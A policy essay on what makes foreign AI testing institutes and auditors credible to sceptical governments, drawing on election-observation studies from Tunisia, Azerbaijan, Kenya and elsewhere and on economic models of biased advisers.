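# What makes foreign AI evaluators and auditors credible to sceptical governments

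## Why governments doubt foreign tests of AI

A health ministry runs its public advice line on an AI model licensed from a company abroad. A government-funded testing institute in another country sends the ministry a report concluding that the model is unsafe. The institute's staff put several thousand questions to the model and, with modest effort, got it to recommend dangerous drug doses. The ministry employs nobody who could repeat the tests, and it knows that companies in the institute's home country sell a competing model. It can switch the line off, which costs money and leaves callers without advice, or keep it running and risk giving callers dangerous advice.

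The number of national institutes that test AI grows every year. Britain set one up in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries that have since done something similar. These institutes test foreign products as well as domestic ones. The British one, the AI Security Institute, has measured the hacking skill of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put them four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Any government choosing a supplier can read that result, but whether it changes anything depends on its credibility, meaning how much an audience changes its belief because of what an evaluator reports.

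### Who does the testing

An evaluator is a body that tests an AI system and reports what it can do or how safe it is. National institutes, private firms and non-profits all do this across borders. The national institutes work alone or jointly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). For example, the US testing centre has published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The centre is a Commerce Department unit, called CAISI from 2025 and CAISSI by November 2026.

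An auditor checks an organisation's systems, records and practices against a stated standard. Unlike an evaluator, who can work with just the model and a list of questions, an auditor needs access to the company's internal workings. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of the leading developers see model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and interview staff. Very few outsiders get close to this much access. Most outside assessment still relies on public information and products, and when a developer does open its files, it is usually under a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the lowest, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

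Newspapers and legislators often use "evaluator" and "auditor" interchangeably. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to protect humans from AI*, describes evaluators as a new class of professionals who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them.

Detection services judge whether content is AI-generated, manipulated or part of a disinformation campaign. Technology firms, universities and advocacy groups offer these judgments to newsrooms and election officials in other countries. Their verdicts concern a single video or a cluster of accounts. They often come in the last days before a vote and can amount to calling a politician a liar.

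### What a government may suspect

A sceptical government is one that suspects an evaluator of serving a foreign state, company or donor. It may have several separate worries, and answering one usually does not resolve the others.

The most obvious reason for doubt is commercial advantage. An institute that fails a foreign model helps its own country's developers, whether it means to or not. Even a body with a decent claim to neutrality has this problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the British institute is well placed to act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. In the same article, they urge the institute to help British testing firms win contracts, in a domestic market that the government estimates could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Both may be good ideas, but a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta could fairly ask whether the testers were approaching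 it as neutral brokers or to win business for British firms.

Private evaluators who take money from the developer can be accused of passing models they should fail. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly constructed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A government may therefore distrust a favourable foreign assessment as much as a damning one.

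Governments also worry about espionage, which is a separate concern from whether a foreign tester's findings can be trusted. A test needs deep access to be worthwhile, but that access also exposes trade secrets. A tester who learns how to make a health ministry's model misbehave also learns something about how to attack the ministry.

Security worries arise even between close allies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. Officials wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official was blunter, saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Washington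 dropped the request 17 days later, which The Straits Times interpreted as a softer stance on international safety work in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Since Washington hesitated even over British testers, a government with no such alliance can be expected to hesitate much longer.

Governments also have reason to suspect political interference in foreign tests. A state that wants another government to drop a Chinese or American supplier stands to benefit from a damning test and can choose when to publish it. States are willing to use AI models as instruments of policy. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government with that power can also influence who gets to test the models.

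A subtler doubt concerns who funds the evaluator. A non-profit evaluator may depend on grants from foreign states or philanthropists, and a donor who believes that AI endangers everyone will tend to fund people who look for dangers. This affects the findings even if nobody falsifies a result, because the choice of what to test for shapes what testers find. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and imposing cooling-off periods on staff who move between auditing and industry. Disclosure seems clearly worthwhile, but a sceptical government may object to the donor it reveals.

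Even an honest institute can run tests that fit local languages poorly. Suppose it tested the model in English, but the ministry's callers speak Amharic. The ministry then learns little from a pass about the answers its callers will get, and a fail may concern a weakness that none of them will meet.

An audience therefore wants an evaluator that is capable, meaning able to find faults, and unbiased, meaning willing to report them whoever they hurt. The psychologists Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) separated these qualities in experiments where people judged the value of used cars from the opinions of sources who differed in expertise and bias. They found that each opinion had less influence as more opinions came in, and less still when the others came from credible sources. If ministries behave like Birnbaum and Stegner's subjects, a foreign report will carry the most weight when they have no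 other evidence to check it against.

### Three audiences

Citizens, the government whose AI system was tested and third governments have different reasons to believe the same verdict. Citizens mostly learn about a technical report from a headline that names a country. The government whose system was tested often knows more about it than the testers do, and may accept a finding in private while denouncing it in public. A third government has to decide whether to buy, ban or ignore somebody else's product. The health ministry is in this last group, but if it had trained the model itself, its own system would be the one under test.

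The best evidence on how much the accuser's identity matters comes from citizens of third countries. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey about alleged Russian war crimes in Ukraine. Some respondents read that the United States had accused Russia, others that the International Criminal Court had, and a control group read neither. On average, the American accusation lowered people's belief that Russia had committed the crimes, and it lowered their support for sanctions. The court's accusation generally moved opinion the intended way, though often by too little to distinguish from chance. The American accusation also reduced trust in the United States as a source, while the court's accusation increased trust in the court.

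This result is discouraging for an AI institute attached to a great power, because one badly received report may make the next harder to believe. But the respondents were members of the public answering questions about a war. A ministry has staff and files to consult and a contract at stake, so it may well react differently. The experiment also provides no evidence about how the accused government reacts.

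Which evaluator a government should want also depends on whom it must convince. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, model a policy maker who must decide on a project of uncertain value and can consult one better-informed adviser. If the decision is hers alone, her best adviser leans towards the project exactly as much as she does, because he will then recommend it only when she would choose it herself if she knew what he knows. If parliament must approve the project and leans strongly the other way, she does better with an adviser closer to parliament's view. His advice is less useful to her, but it gives her a better chance of winning the vote. A health minister could likewise trust an ally's institute completely and still need a different one to convince the opposition.

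### How a biased source can still inform

A government may have good reason to listen to an evaluator it thinks biased. In Calvert's (1985) model, set out in *The value of biased information*, a rational decision maker who receives imperfect advice should, in some reasonable circumstances, prefer an adviser who shares her leanings, even if that advice is no easier to get. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts the decision maker to trouble in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot. For example, if the minister's most enthusiastic aide tells her to cancel the advice line, she should probably cancel it.

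This example uses invented numbers to apply the idea to AI tests. Suppose the ministry thinks, before the report arrives, that the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Suppose also that 200 such models, 100 safe and 100 unsafe, are sent to three evaluators. One evaluator is impartial, one is hostile to the developer and one is friendly to it.

| Evaluator | "Unsafe" verdicts on 100 unsafe models | "Unsafe" verdicts on 100 safe models | Chance the model is unsafe after an "unsafe" verdict | Chance the model is safe after a "safe" verdict |
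|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Hostile | 95 | 70 | 58% | 86% |
| Friendly | 30 | 5 | 86% | 58% |

The impartial evaluator calls 100 models unsafe and is right about 90 of them, so its "unsafe" verdict raises the ministry's estimate that a model is unsafe from 50% to 90%. The hostile evaluator calls 165 models unsafe and is right about 95, so its "unsafe" verdict raises the estimate only to about 58%. But it calls just 35 models safe, and 30 of those are, so its "safe" verdict is nearly as reliable as the impartial evaluator's. For the same reason, a friendly evaluator's criticism is strong evidence, while its praise is weak evidence.

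But the hostile evaluator clears only 35 models in 200, so the ministry will seldom receive a "safe" verdict, which is the one it could learn from. The effect of a verdict also depends on what the ministry already believes. A ministry that has used the model happily for a year might put the chance of danger at 10%. An "unsafe" verdict would then raise that to 50% if the source is impartial, but only to 13% if the source is hostile.

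An accusation can even make a ministry that reasons correctly less inclined to believe a model is unsafe. Suppose a rival's institute targets the strongest competitors, which are also the safest, and condemns 80 of the 100 safe models but only 60 of the 100 unsafe ones. When the institute calls a model unsafe, the ministry's probability that the model is unsafe should fall from 50% to about 43%. Some of the backlash that Chaudoin and Lim measured might reflect this reasoning.

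The larger problem is that the ministry does not know these rates, because the dispute is about how hostile the institute is. The best evidence is probably the institute's past verdicts, especially those that hurt its own side.

Neutrality does not guarantee credibility either. In *Which Side Are You On?*, a working paper published the following year in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Kydd (2002) models a mediator who tries to prevent a war by telling one side that the other will fight. In his model, a mediator who favours neither side has no stake in the terms of a settlement but is worse off if war breaks out. She therefore has reason to warn each side that its opponent is resolute, whether or not that is true, because the warning lowers demands and makes peace more likely. Both sides can work this out, so they discount what she tells them. Only a mediator who favours the side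 she is advising can credibly counsel restraint, because she would have been willing to say that the opponent was weak.

Kydd illustrates this with two crises. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and the Argentines did not believe him. In June 1999 the Russian envoy Victor Chernomyrdin, whose government leaned towards Serbia, persuaded Slobodan Milosevic to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. The contrast fits the model well, but two cases cannot establish much. NATO had also been bombing Serbia for months by then, which may be much of the reason Milosevic accepted.

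A sceptical government can discount warnings even from an AI institute with no commercial stake. If the institute's staff care only about preventing accidents, they gain from every "unsafe" verdict that makes a ministry more careful, and this alone is a reason to doubt them. How strong the reason is depends on how much the ministry has to take on trust. Kydd's mediators use what economists call cheap talk, messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot verify. A test result is only partly like that, since someone with access to the model and the test questions can run the test again.

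### Why elections are a useful comparison

Foreign election observers have had these problems for much longer than AI evaluators. *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde, 2011) describes them as official delegations of foreigners that a government invites to report on the credibility of its vote, with access from voter registration to the final count. When the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked for observers in 1958, the United Nations and the Organization of American States both declined. By 2006, more than 80% of the world's elections had international observers. Even rulers who meant to cheat, including Robert Mugabe and Slobodan Milosevic, sought out reputable observers.

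Hyde argues that governments invite election observers to signal that they are democratic, which can bring aid, investment and prestige. Once enough governments do this, refusing starts to look like an admission of cheating. Many foreign commentators took Iran's failure to invite observers in 2009 as evidence that its government had stolen the election. This history is useful for thinking about AI evaluators because outsiders repeatedly judged sovereign governments in front of all three audiences, and researchers could study who believed them.

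The comparison has limits. An election is a public event with an announced date and many witnesses, whereas a model sits on a company's servers and outsiders see only what the company, or increasingly its government, lets them see. The British institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models in September 2026 and, according to Kelly, did not give them to the British testers first. There is no norm yet of treating an untested model as unsafe, so a developer that keeps foreign testers out faces much milder consequences than Iran did.

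A report on a past election stays accurate, but an AI model can change after it is tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. The health ministry may therefore be reading about a version that its callers no longer reach. On the other hand, a ministry with the right staff and access could repeat an AI test to check the evaluator's results, whereas nobody can rerun an election to check the observers'. Repeating the test is harder when the evaluator relies on a held-out benchmark, a set of test tasks that it keeps private so that developers cannot train on them.

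Weapons inspection is a closer parallel to AI testing than election observation is when secrecy is the main difficulty. Hyde herself links inspections to elections, noting that other states expect countries such as Iraq and North Korea to admit inspectors, and assume that countries that refuse have illicit weapons.

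## Tunisia 2014: which election observers voters believed

On 21 December 2014 Tunisians freely chose a president for the first time. Beji Caid Essebsi, who had served under the old dictatorship, won the runoff with 56% of the vote. Observers from the African Union, the Arab League, the European Union, three American organisations and several Tunisian groups reported some flaws, such as illegal campaigning outside polling stations, but agreed that the result reflected the will of the people. Because the observers agreed, researchers could ask whether Tunisians believed some of them more than others without having to account for differences in their conclusions.

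In *Who's There?*, the political scientists Bush and Prather (2018) describe an experiment they put into a national face-to-face survey of 1,107 people in the two weeks after the vote. A dice roll assigned each respondent to one of six groups. The control group heard nothing about observers. The other five heard that observers had come at the government's invitation, had watched the voting and counting across the country, and had planned to report any fraud. Each of these groups heard a different origin for the observers: the Arab League, the African Union, the European Union, the United States or Tunisia. Everyone then answered yes or no to whether they trusted the results and whether the results reflected the will of the people. The interviewers left out the observers' verdicts, so what the five groups heard differed only in the observers' origin.

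On average, hearing about observers made no difference to trust in the election. Only hearing about the Arab League's observers raised it. The table shows Bush and Prather's estimates as odds, adjusted for age, vote and other differences between respondents. A figure of 1 means no difference.

| Observers named | Odds of a more trusting answer about the election, compared with the control group | Odds of calling the observers capable, compared with US observers | Odds of calling the observers biased, compared with US observers |
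|---|---|---|---|
| Arab League | 1.65 | 2.10 | 0.59 |
| European Union | 0.98 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Tunisia | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| United States | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| African Union | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

About three-quarters of the control group already thought the election credible, which left little room for improvement. For a person with a 75% chance of answering yes to both questions, the Arab League's figure of 1.65 would mean a chance of about 83%. This gain is modest and not very certain, because a gap this large between the Arab League group and the control group would turn up about 7% of the time even if the name made no difference. The evidence that the Arab League did better than the United States and the African Union is stronger, as the equivalent figures are about 2% and under 1%.

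The gain came mostly from people who had not voted for Essebsi. Nearly all his supporters were already satisfied. Supporting him multiplied the odds of a more trusting answer by about ten, far more than any observer did.

### Why the Arab League did best

Specialists in election observation rate the Arab League poorly. Its missions have been small, lasted only a few days and followed no standard method, and few of its member states are democracies. Bush and Prather note that scholars who list reputable observers leave it out.

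The respondents who had heard about observers also said whether they thought those observers could detect fraud and whether they favoured a party. Two-thirds judged the observers they had heard about both capable and unbiased, and the Arab League's observers did best on the two measures combined. Respondents thought the African Union's observers were the least biased but not especially capable, and hearing about them did not increase trust in the election. This fits Bush and Prather's argument that an audience wants observers to be both capable and unbiased.

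The European Union fits this explanation less well. Its ratings were statistically indistinguishable from the Arab League's, yet only the Arab League raised trust. Bush and Prather estimate that the ratings explain roughly two-fifths of the Arab League's advantage over the other observers. That estimate is uncertain because the ratings were not randomly assigned and respondents gave them just after saying whether they trusted the election. Trusting the election may have led some respondents to rate the observers more highly.

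Bush and Prather attribute the Arab League observers' high ratings to closeness, though they inferred this and did not ask respondents for their reasons. The observers shared Tunisia's language, religion and colonial history, so Tunisians could expect them to understand what they saw. The Gulf monarchies could pay for a proper mission. The League also had no obvious favourite, because its members were divided over the region's politics: Saudi Arabia supported secularists, Qatar supported Islamists, and Kuwait and Oman stayed out.

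Closeness in this sense is different from affection. In the study, 63% of respondents felt favourably towards Arab states, compared with 80% for the European Union, and in a 2013 survey just 19% of Tunisians had much confidence in the Arab League. Tunisian observers knew the country best, but hearing about them did not raise trust, perhaps because some belonged to political parties and others seemed short of money or experience. Knowing the country without having an obvious stake in who ran it seems to have helped the Arab League.

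The observers' professional reputation probably had little influence because few people knew about it. After the October 2014 parliamentary election, only a third of respondents had heard anything about the observers' conclusions. People who know nothing about an observer group's methods or record have to judge it by the countries behind it.

An AI institute whose standing rests on expert opinion may have the same problem, because better methods will not change minds abroad if nobody there hears about them. In *Election Observers and Perceptions of Electoral Credibility*, a policy brief on the Tunisian work, Agnihotri advises donors to build the capacity of organisations that local people are likely to trust. For AI, this could mean paying for a regional testing body whose staff speak the users' languages and whose member states buy from rival suppliers. The idea is reasonable, but the Tunisian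 experiment did not test whether extra capacity makes a trusted body better at its job.

### When observers give a verdict

Experiments in which people hear a verdict are closer to the situation of AI evaluators, who publish their findings. Bush and Prather had run one two months earlier, after the parliamentary election. *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility* (Bush and Prather, 2017) describes the experiment, which involved about 980 Tunisians. Interviewers read some of them praise from the observers' real reports, others criticism from the same reports, and the rest neither. The praise mentioned clean and transparent campaigns, and the criticism mentioned allegations of vote buying. A flyer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down reinforced the message.

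On a scale from 1 to 4, people who heard praise trusted the election about 0.1 points more than people who heard criticism. Neither group differed clearly from the control group. For comparison, supporters of the winning party scored about 0.5 points higher than everyone else. Whether the interviewer attributed the report to American or Tunisian observers made no detectable difference.

Criticism mainly affected voters for Ennahda, the Islamist party that came second. It lowered their trust considerably, while praise did not raise it. Neither affected voters for the winning party. Bush and Prather suggest that Ennahda voters may have been less sure of their opinion and so more open to evidence, or that they may have welcomed evidence that suited them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

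Bush and Prather later ran surveys in the United States in 2016, 2018 and 2020 and in Georgia in 2018. Their chapter *Monitors' Effects*, in the book *Monitors and Meddlers* (2022), reports that in all three countries, merely hearing that international monitors were present did not raise trust. Trust was modestly higher after positive reports than after negative ones in Tunisia and the United States, but not in Georgia.

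These averages hide some variation. Inken von Borzyskowski, who reviews the book in Weeks, Daxecker and colleagues (2025), *Roundtable Review 16-30*, points out that the result for monitors' presence combines high-quality observers with weaker ones. High-quality observers alone raised trust in the United States in 2016 and, less certainly, in 2020. They did not raise it in Georgia, where positive reports even seem to have lowered trust. Bush and Prather suggest a backlash, though they had not expected one.

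In the United States, as in Tunisia, negative reports lowered trust among the losing side's supporters but had no effect on the winners' supporters. A critical AI test might likewise persuade a minister's opponents long before it persuades the minister who chose the model.

### Conflicting results from Jordan and Kosovo

Benstead, Kao and Lust (2020), in *Does It Matter What Observers Say?*, found no average effect of either praise or criticism. They gave 3,361 Jordanians and Tunisians a positive statement, a negative one or none, adapting the wording from real reports by the Carter Center, an American observer group. They then asked how far the last parliamentary election had represented the will of the people. The Tunisian interviews took place seven months after the vote. Bush and Prather had asked within a week, so the small effect they found may have faded by then.

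That explanation does not work for Jordan, where some people reacted strongly even though the interviews took place 15 months after the vote. Among Jordanians who were very satisfied with their government, praise from the observers lowered the share who called the election highly representative by 26 percentage points. Benstead and colleagues call this a backfire effect and attribute it to resentment of Western influence. In earlier polls, 45% of Jordanians had disagreed that Americans are good people, compared with 28% of Tunisians.

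Their account is plausible but incomplete. A backfire effect usually means that people harden their opinion when they hear something they disagree with, but these Jordanians became more negative after hearing something that should have pleased them. Benstead and colleagues also lacked the data to test whether it was the Jordanians who distrusted the observers who reacted this way.

In Kosovo, by contrast, information about monitors did help. For *Building Confidence in Elections*, Brancati (2014) varied how much people knew about the monitors' responsibilities in the 2009 and 2010 municipal elections. Those who knew more thought the elections were freer and fairer and gave the monitors some of the credit, but they were no more likely to vote. *When Do Voters See Fraud?*, which covers Malawi and Kenya, also found that the presence of observers affects how reliable voters think the count is.

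Both findings conflict with the book's conclusion about monitors' presence. The amount of detail probably doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Bush and Prather's Tunisian interviewers had also described what observers do. The monitors in Brancati's experiment were European, and people in Kosovo may have trusted Europeans more than Tunisians did.

### Whether officials judge as citizens do

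In a survey experiment, people receive one message and give their opinion minutes later. Von Borzyskowski notes that outside the survey, people hear from several observer groups, political parties, the media and their neighbours at once. Another reviewer, Ursula Daxecker, argues that domestic politicians may strongly influence how citizens react to a foreign report. The more serious limitation for AI tests is that all these respondents were members of the public, not officials.

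Özkaraca and Pratt (2026), in *Blaming the Refs*, presented the same imaginary Kenyan election dispute to about 1,000 Kenyans and to 205 current or former US foreign policy officials, who took part in a simulated National Security Council meeting. Both groups believed a critical observer report. It lowered the Kenyans' rating of the election by about 2 points, from an average of 5.1 out of 10, and the officials' confidence in the election by about 25 points out of 100.

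The Kenyans reacted similarly whether the report came from the African Union or the European Union, so an observer's identity may matter less when its verdict is clear. But Chaudoin and Lim's respondents also heard a clear accusation, and they cared a good deal about who made it.

The two groups reacted differently when the Kenyan government responded to the criticism. Some participants read a credibility attack, meaning a government's public attempt to discredit a body that criticised it. The president said the observers relied on biased sources and should respect Kenya's sovereignty. On average, the attack did not improve the Kenyans' opinion of the election, and if anything they thought slightly better of the observers afterwards. Among the officials, it restored about 8 of the 25 lost points, but it also made them less willing to continue aid to Kenya.

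Officials may therefore be more easily persuaded than citizens to discount a critical finding. The evidence is weak, because only about 2% of the officials Özkaraca and Pratt contacted took part, and the 8-point recovery could be due to chance. These officials were also judging another country's election, as a third government would, and had no particular reason to suspect the observers.

### Trust in a weak observer

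Tunisians' confidence in the Arab League did no obvious harm in 2014, because the election was largely clean. A careful mission and a careless one would have reached the same verdict, so voters could not learn which kind they were trusting. In a rigged election, the same confidence could help the government get away with fraud. Bush and Prather conclude that the observers most likely to improve Tunisia's elections were not the ones Tunisians were most likely to trust, though they do not class the Arab League with the low-quality monitors that approve flawed elections. They judge the observers' quality from expert opinion and each mission's known size and methods, since nobody had measured how much fraud each mission could detect.

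Whether people believe an evaluator and whether they should believe it need to be measured separately, because a regional testing body might persuade every official surveyed and still miss most of the faults in the models it tests. To measure belief in an AI evaluator, a researcher could ask officials what they think of a model before and after they read the evaluator's report. To test whether the evaluator deserves that belief, the researcher could give it models with known faults, including its sponsors' own products, and count how many of the faults it finds and reports.

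## Azerbaijan 2020: observers who approve flawed elections

Unlike Tunisia's 2014 vote, Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of 9 February 2020 had serious flaws, and the foreigners who watched it gave opposite verdicts.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body that includes Azerbaijan, led the most critical mission. Its election office, ODIHR, had a core team in Baku from January and 26 long-term observers around the country. Parliamentarians from the OSCE and the Council of Europe joined them for election day, when 356 observers watched voting in 1,296 polling stations and counting in 119. ODIHR's *Republic of Azerbaijan Early Parliamentary Elections 9 February 2020* (2020) describes ballot-box stuffing, and a count that went badly in more than half of the polling stations where observers watched it. Most of the 1,314 candidates offered no alternative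 to the ruling party's policies, and 81 of the 82 sitting members who ran again won. ODIHR did credit the election commission with good organisation.

The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics, called the same election "competitive, open, free and consistent with the principles of democratic elections". *Zombies Ahead* (Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) contrasts the CIS mission's ten-page final report with ODIHR's 42-page one. The mission had 252 observers from eight countries and had been at work since 19 January, so its size and time in the country would not have shown that it was unreliable. Its early praise was a better sign. At 10:42 on the morning of the vote, Azernews' *Head of CIS observer mission* (2020) quoted the mission's head, Viktor Guminsky, congratulating the election commission on its work for an open and democratic election.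 Two days earlier, Azernews had reported his view that all the conditions for a free and fair vote were in place.

A third verdict came from six members of parliament sent by the Organization for Democracy and Economic Development, known as GUAM after its members Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Moldova. They declared that the election met the standards of the OSCE and the Council of Europe, although those organisations' own observers had just concluded that it did not. One of the six called it "free and fair", according to Trend's *GUAM PA Observer Group makes official statement following Azerbaijan's parliamentary elections*. At a later parliamentary election, a GUAM group visited seven polling stations, all in Baku, and approved the vote in much the same words.

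Azerbaijan's election commission counted 883 international monitors from 59 organisations and 58 countries, and most of the organisations endorsed the vote. *Problematic International Observation of the Azerbaijani 2020 Parliamentary Elections* (Shekhovtsov, 2020) concludes that the authorities chose missions they expected to be lenient. Azerbaijani media then used loyal observers to discredit the OSCE-led findings, and misquoted some independent observers who had been critical.

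The effort does not seem to have impressed every foreign ministry. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Azerbaijan parliamentary elections 2020* (2020) repeats the OSCE-led mission's criticism, and *Azerbaijan* (2020), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also relies on that mission's assessment. But Britain and the EU's member states all belong to the OSCE, so they had good reason to trust its mission.

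### How common low-quality monitors are

A low-quality monitor, or zombie monitor, is an election observer that is neither able nor willing to report fraud. Bush and colleagues searched for every international body that observed national elections between 2000 and 2020, excluding long-established rich democracies, and found 141 bodies and 1,067 elections. Low-quality monitors attended about 23% of the elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed fairly steady, and by 2020 the two kinds were attending about the same number of elections.

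These figures depend on the two rules the researchers used to judge quality. Under the simpler rule, a body is low-quality if it has not signed the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, a non-binding code from 2005 with 54 signatories. Under the other, a body is low-quality unless at least half of its final reports are public and run to three pages or more. High-quality monitors' reports average 43 pages. The first rule classifies 107 of the 141 bodies as low-quality, and the second classifies 113, including 14 that signed the declaration. The Arab League, whose observers Tunisians found most reassuring, falls into a middle category.

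Both rules are crude. The signature rule puts the UN human rights office and the Nordic Council on the same list as the CIS, according to the *Supporting Information for "Zombies Ahead"* (2024). Bush and colleagues acknowledge that some bodies observe elections so rarely that they may never have heard of the declaration. The length rule is too lenient, since it counts a ten-page report like the one the CIS wrote on Azerbaijan as adequate.

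A bigger problem is that neither rule tests whether a monitor's verdicts were right. The political scientist Judith Kelley came closer in earlier work by measuring how often each group criticised elections with serious problems. She counted a group as lenient if it criticised fewer than half of them. But her test requires some independent knowledge of which elections were bad, and her data end in 2004.

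One contributor to *"Zombie" election monitors*, a discussion page on the ACE Project's online network for election specialists, objects to calling regional intergovernmental bodies zombies. The contributor would rather challenge these bodies' lack of method and urge them to sign the declaration. This might improve some of them, but it would also make the signature a weaker sign of quality, because a body under pressure can sign without changing anything else.

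### Why governments invite them

Both democracies and autocracies invite low-quality election monitors. South Africa and Zimbabwe have hosted observers from the Southern African Development Community (SADC), and Ukraine and Uzbekistan have hosted observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS). The usual explanation is that rulers who plan to cheat want somebody to vouch for them, but this doesn't explain why democracies invite these monitors too.

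Bush and colleagues find that a country's foreign ties predict whether it hosts low-quality election monitors more reliably than its own level of democracy does. With other factors held at their averages, a country that exports nothing to Russia has a 42% chance of hosting a low-quality monitor, compared with 60% for one that sends a quarter of its exports there. The chance is about 58% for a country whose partners in regional organisations are mostly deeply authoritarian, and 37% for one whose partners are mostly democratic. The link with a country's own level of democracy is weaker, and it is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for recent political change and income.

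There are several plausible reasons for this. A government may invite a friendly power's observers to keep that power's investment, arms or political support. Russia has long accused the OSCE of double standards, and governments close to it have a ready supply of alternative observers. Some regional organisations expect their members to invite their observers. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, for example, describes hosting its observers as a sign of solidarity. Leaders who meet regularly at summits can also learn from each other what works.

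The statistics are less clear-cut than the headline result suggests, and they cannot separate these explanations. The CIS is Russian-led and the busiest of the low-quality monitors, so some link between Russian ties and low-quality monitoring is almost inevitable. The effect of authoritarian partners is hard to distinguish from that of shared memberships with Russia. Regime type may also matter more than the main analysis implies. Partial democracies are more likely to host low-quality monitors than full democracies or the harshest autocracies, and a linear model understates a pattern that rises and then falls. Ties to China show no clear association with low-quality monitoring.

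If AI testing develops in the same way, a government might accept a friendly certificate just to stay on good terms with the country that supplies its chips or cloud computing, without intending to deceive its public.

### Trained observers who cannot publish

SADC looks more like a serious monitor than GUAM does. It trains its observers, has a code of conduct and watched 56 elections between 2000 and 2020. Yet its member states do not let it release its missions' final reports, and Bush and colleagues class it as low-quality. Its public statements tend to be gentle. After Zimbabwe's 2018 election, SADC praised a "remarkable improvement" in civil and political rights, while the National Democratic Institute, an American group, mixed praise with criticism.

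Training evidently does not make a monitor candid if the governments it reports on control what it publishes. The Economic Community of West African States has a similar problem. It says it writes detailed final reports, but its members usually block their release. The SADC Parliamentary Forum, a separate body of southern African parliamentarians, also trains its observers, but it has signed the declaration and did criticise Zimbabwe's 2002 election. The Forum often leaves serious irregularities out of its early verdicts, but the comparison still suggests that something other than a lack of skill keeps SADC from being candid.

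SADC's unpublished reports may be frank, and a government that reads one in private might act on it, but voters and other governments cannot learn from it. This matters for capacity-building, which in AI would mean giving a sceptical government the staff, tools and data to run or check tests itself. If a council of ministers has to approve each report, a donor could train fifty testers for a regional institute and get no public criticism. It would make sense to settle who controls publication before paying for the training.

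### Whether rival verdicts work

Inviting friendly observers is easy, but it can go wrong. Daxecker and Schneider's *Election Monitoring* compares two cases. In Kazakhstan in 2004, the OSCE and the Council of Europe criticised the parliamentary election, but the CIS approved it. The election commission's website quoted the CIS at length, alongside the more favourable passages from the other two, and no mass protests followed. In Peru in 2000, all three foreign missions condemned the presidential election. Large protests followed, and President Alberto Fujimori eventually resigned and fled to Japan.

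*Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same pattern in 115 countries that were not liberal democracies, from 1990 to 2012. It took observers' verdicts from news reports, since few people read the observers' own reports, and counted protests, clashes and other contentious events in the month after each vote. For an otherwise average election with two observer groups, its model predicts about 12 such events if both groups condemn the vote, and about two if one condemns it and the other approves.

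That difference is large, and it remains after controlling for the quality of the election and for earlier unrest. But governments choose which observers to invite, and one strong enough to attract friendly observers may also be good at preventing protests in ways the data do not capture. The evidence is also thin, because observers clearly disagreed in only 9% of the elections that had more than one group, fewer than 30 in total.

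To avoid the problem of governments choosing their observers, the researchers added an experiment in Turkey. In December 2022 they recruited 583 people through Facebook advertisements and asked them to imagine a close presidential election ten years ahead. Some read that both the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States had found serious problems. Others read that one of the two, picked at random, had found problems and the other had judged the election free and fair. Those who read that the observers disagreed were more likely to think the election fair and less likely to support protests. The sample leaned heavily towards the opposition, as only 14% supported the ruling party.

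The experiment shows that disagreement between observers weakens criticism, but not that a low-quality monitor's approval is enough to do so. The comparison group heard two monitors criticise the election, while the split-verdict group heard one criticise it and one defend it. The difference between the groups could therefore come partly from hearing one fewer critic. In about half of the split verdicts, the defender was the OSCE, which has a strong reputation.

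Özkaraca and Pratt's experiments with Kenyans and US officials avoid both problems. Everyone who read a rebuttal had first read the same critical report. Some then read the president's credibility attack, while others read that the East African Community had found the election free and fair. Kenya belongs to this regional body, which specialists rate as a low-quality monitor. The table compares the effects of the two rebuttals with those of the report.

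| What participants read | Kenyans' rating of the election (0 to 10) | US officials' confidence in the election (0 to 100) | US officials' support for aid to Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical report, compared with no report | Down about 2 | Down about 25 | Down, but possibly by chance |
| Critical report plus credibility attack, compared with the report alone | No clear change | Up about 8 | Down |
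| Critical report plus friendly monitor, compared with the report alone | No clear change | Up by a similar amount | No clear change |

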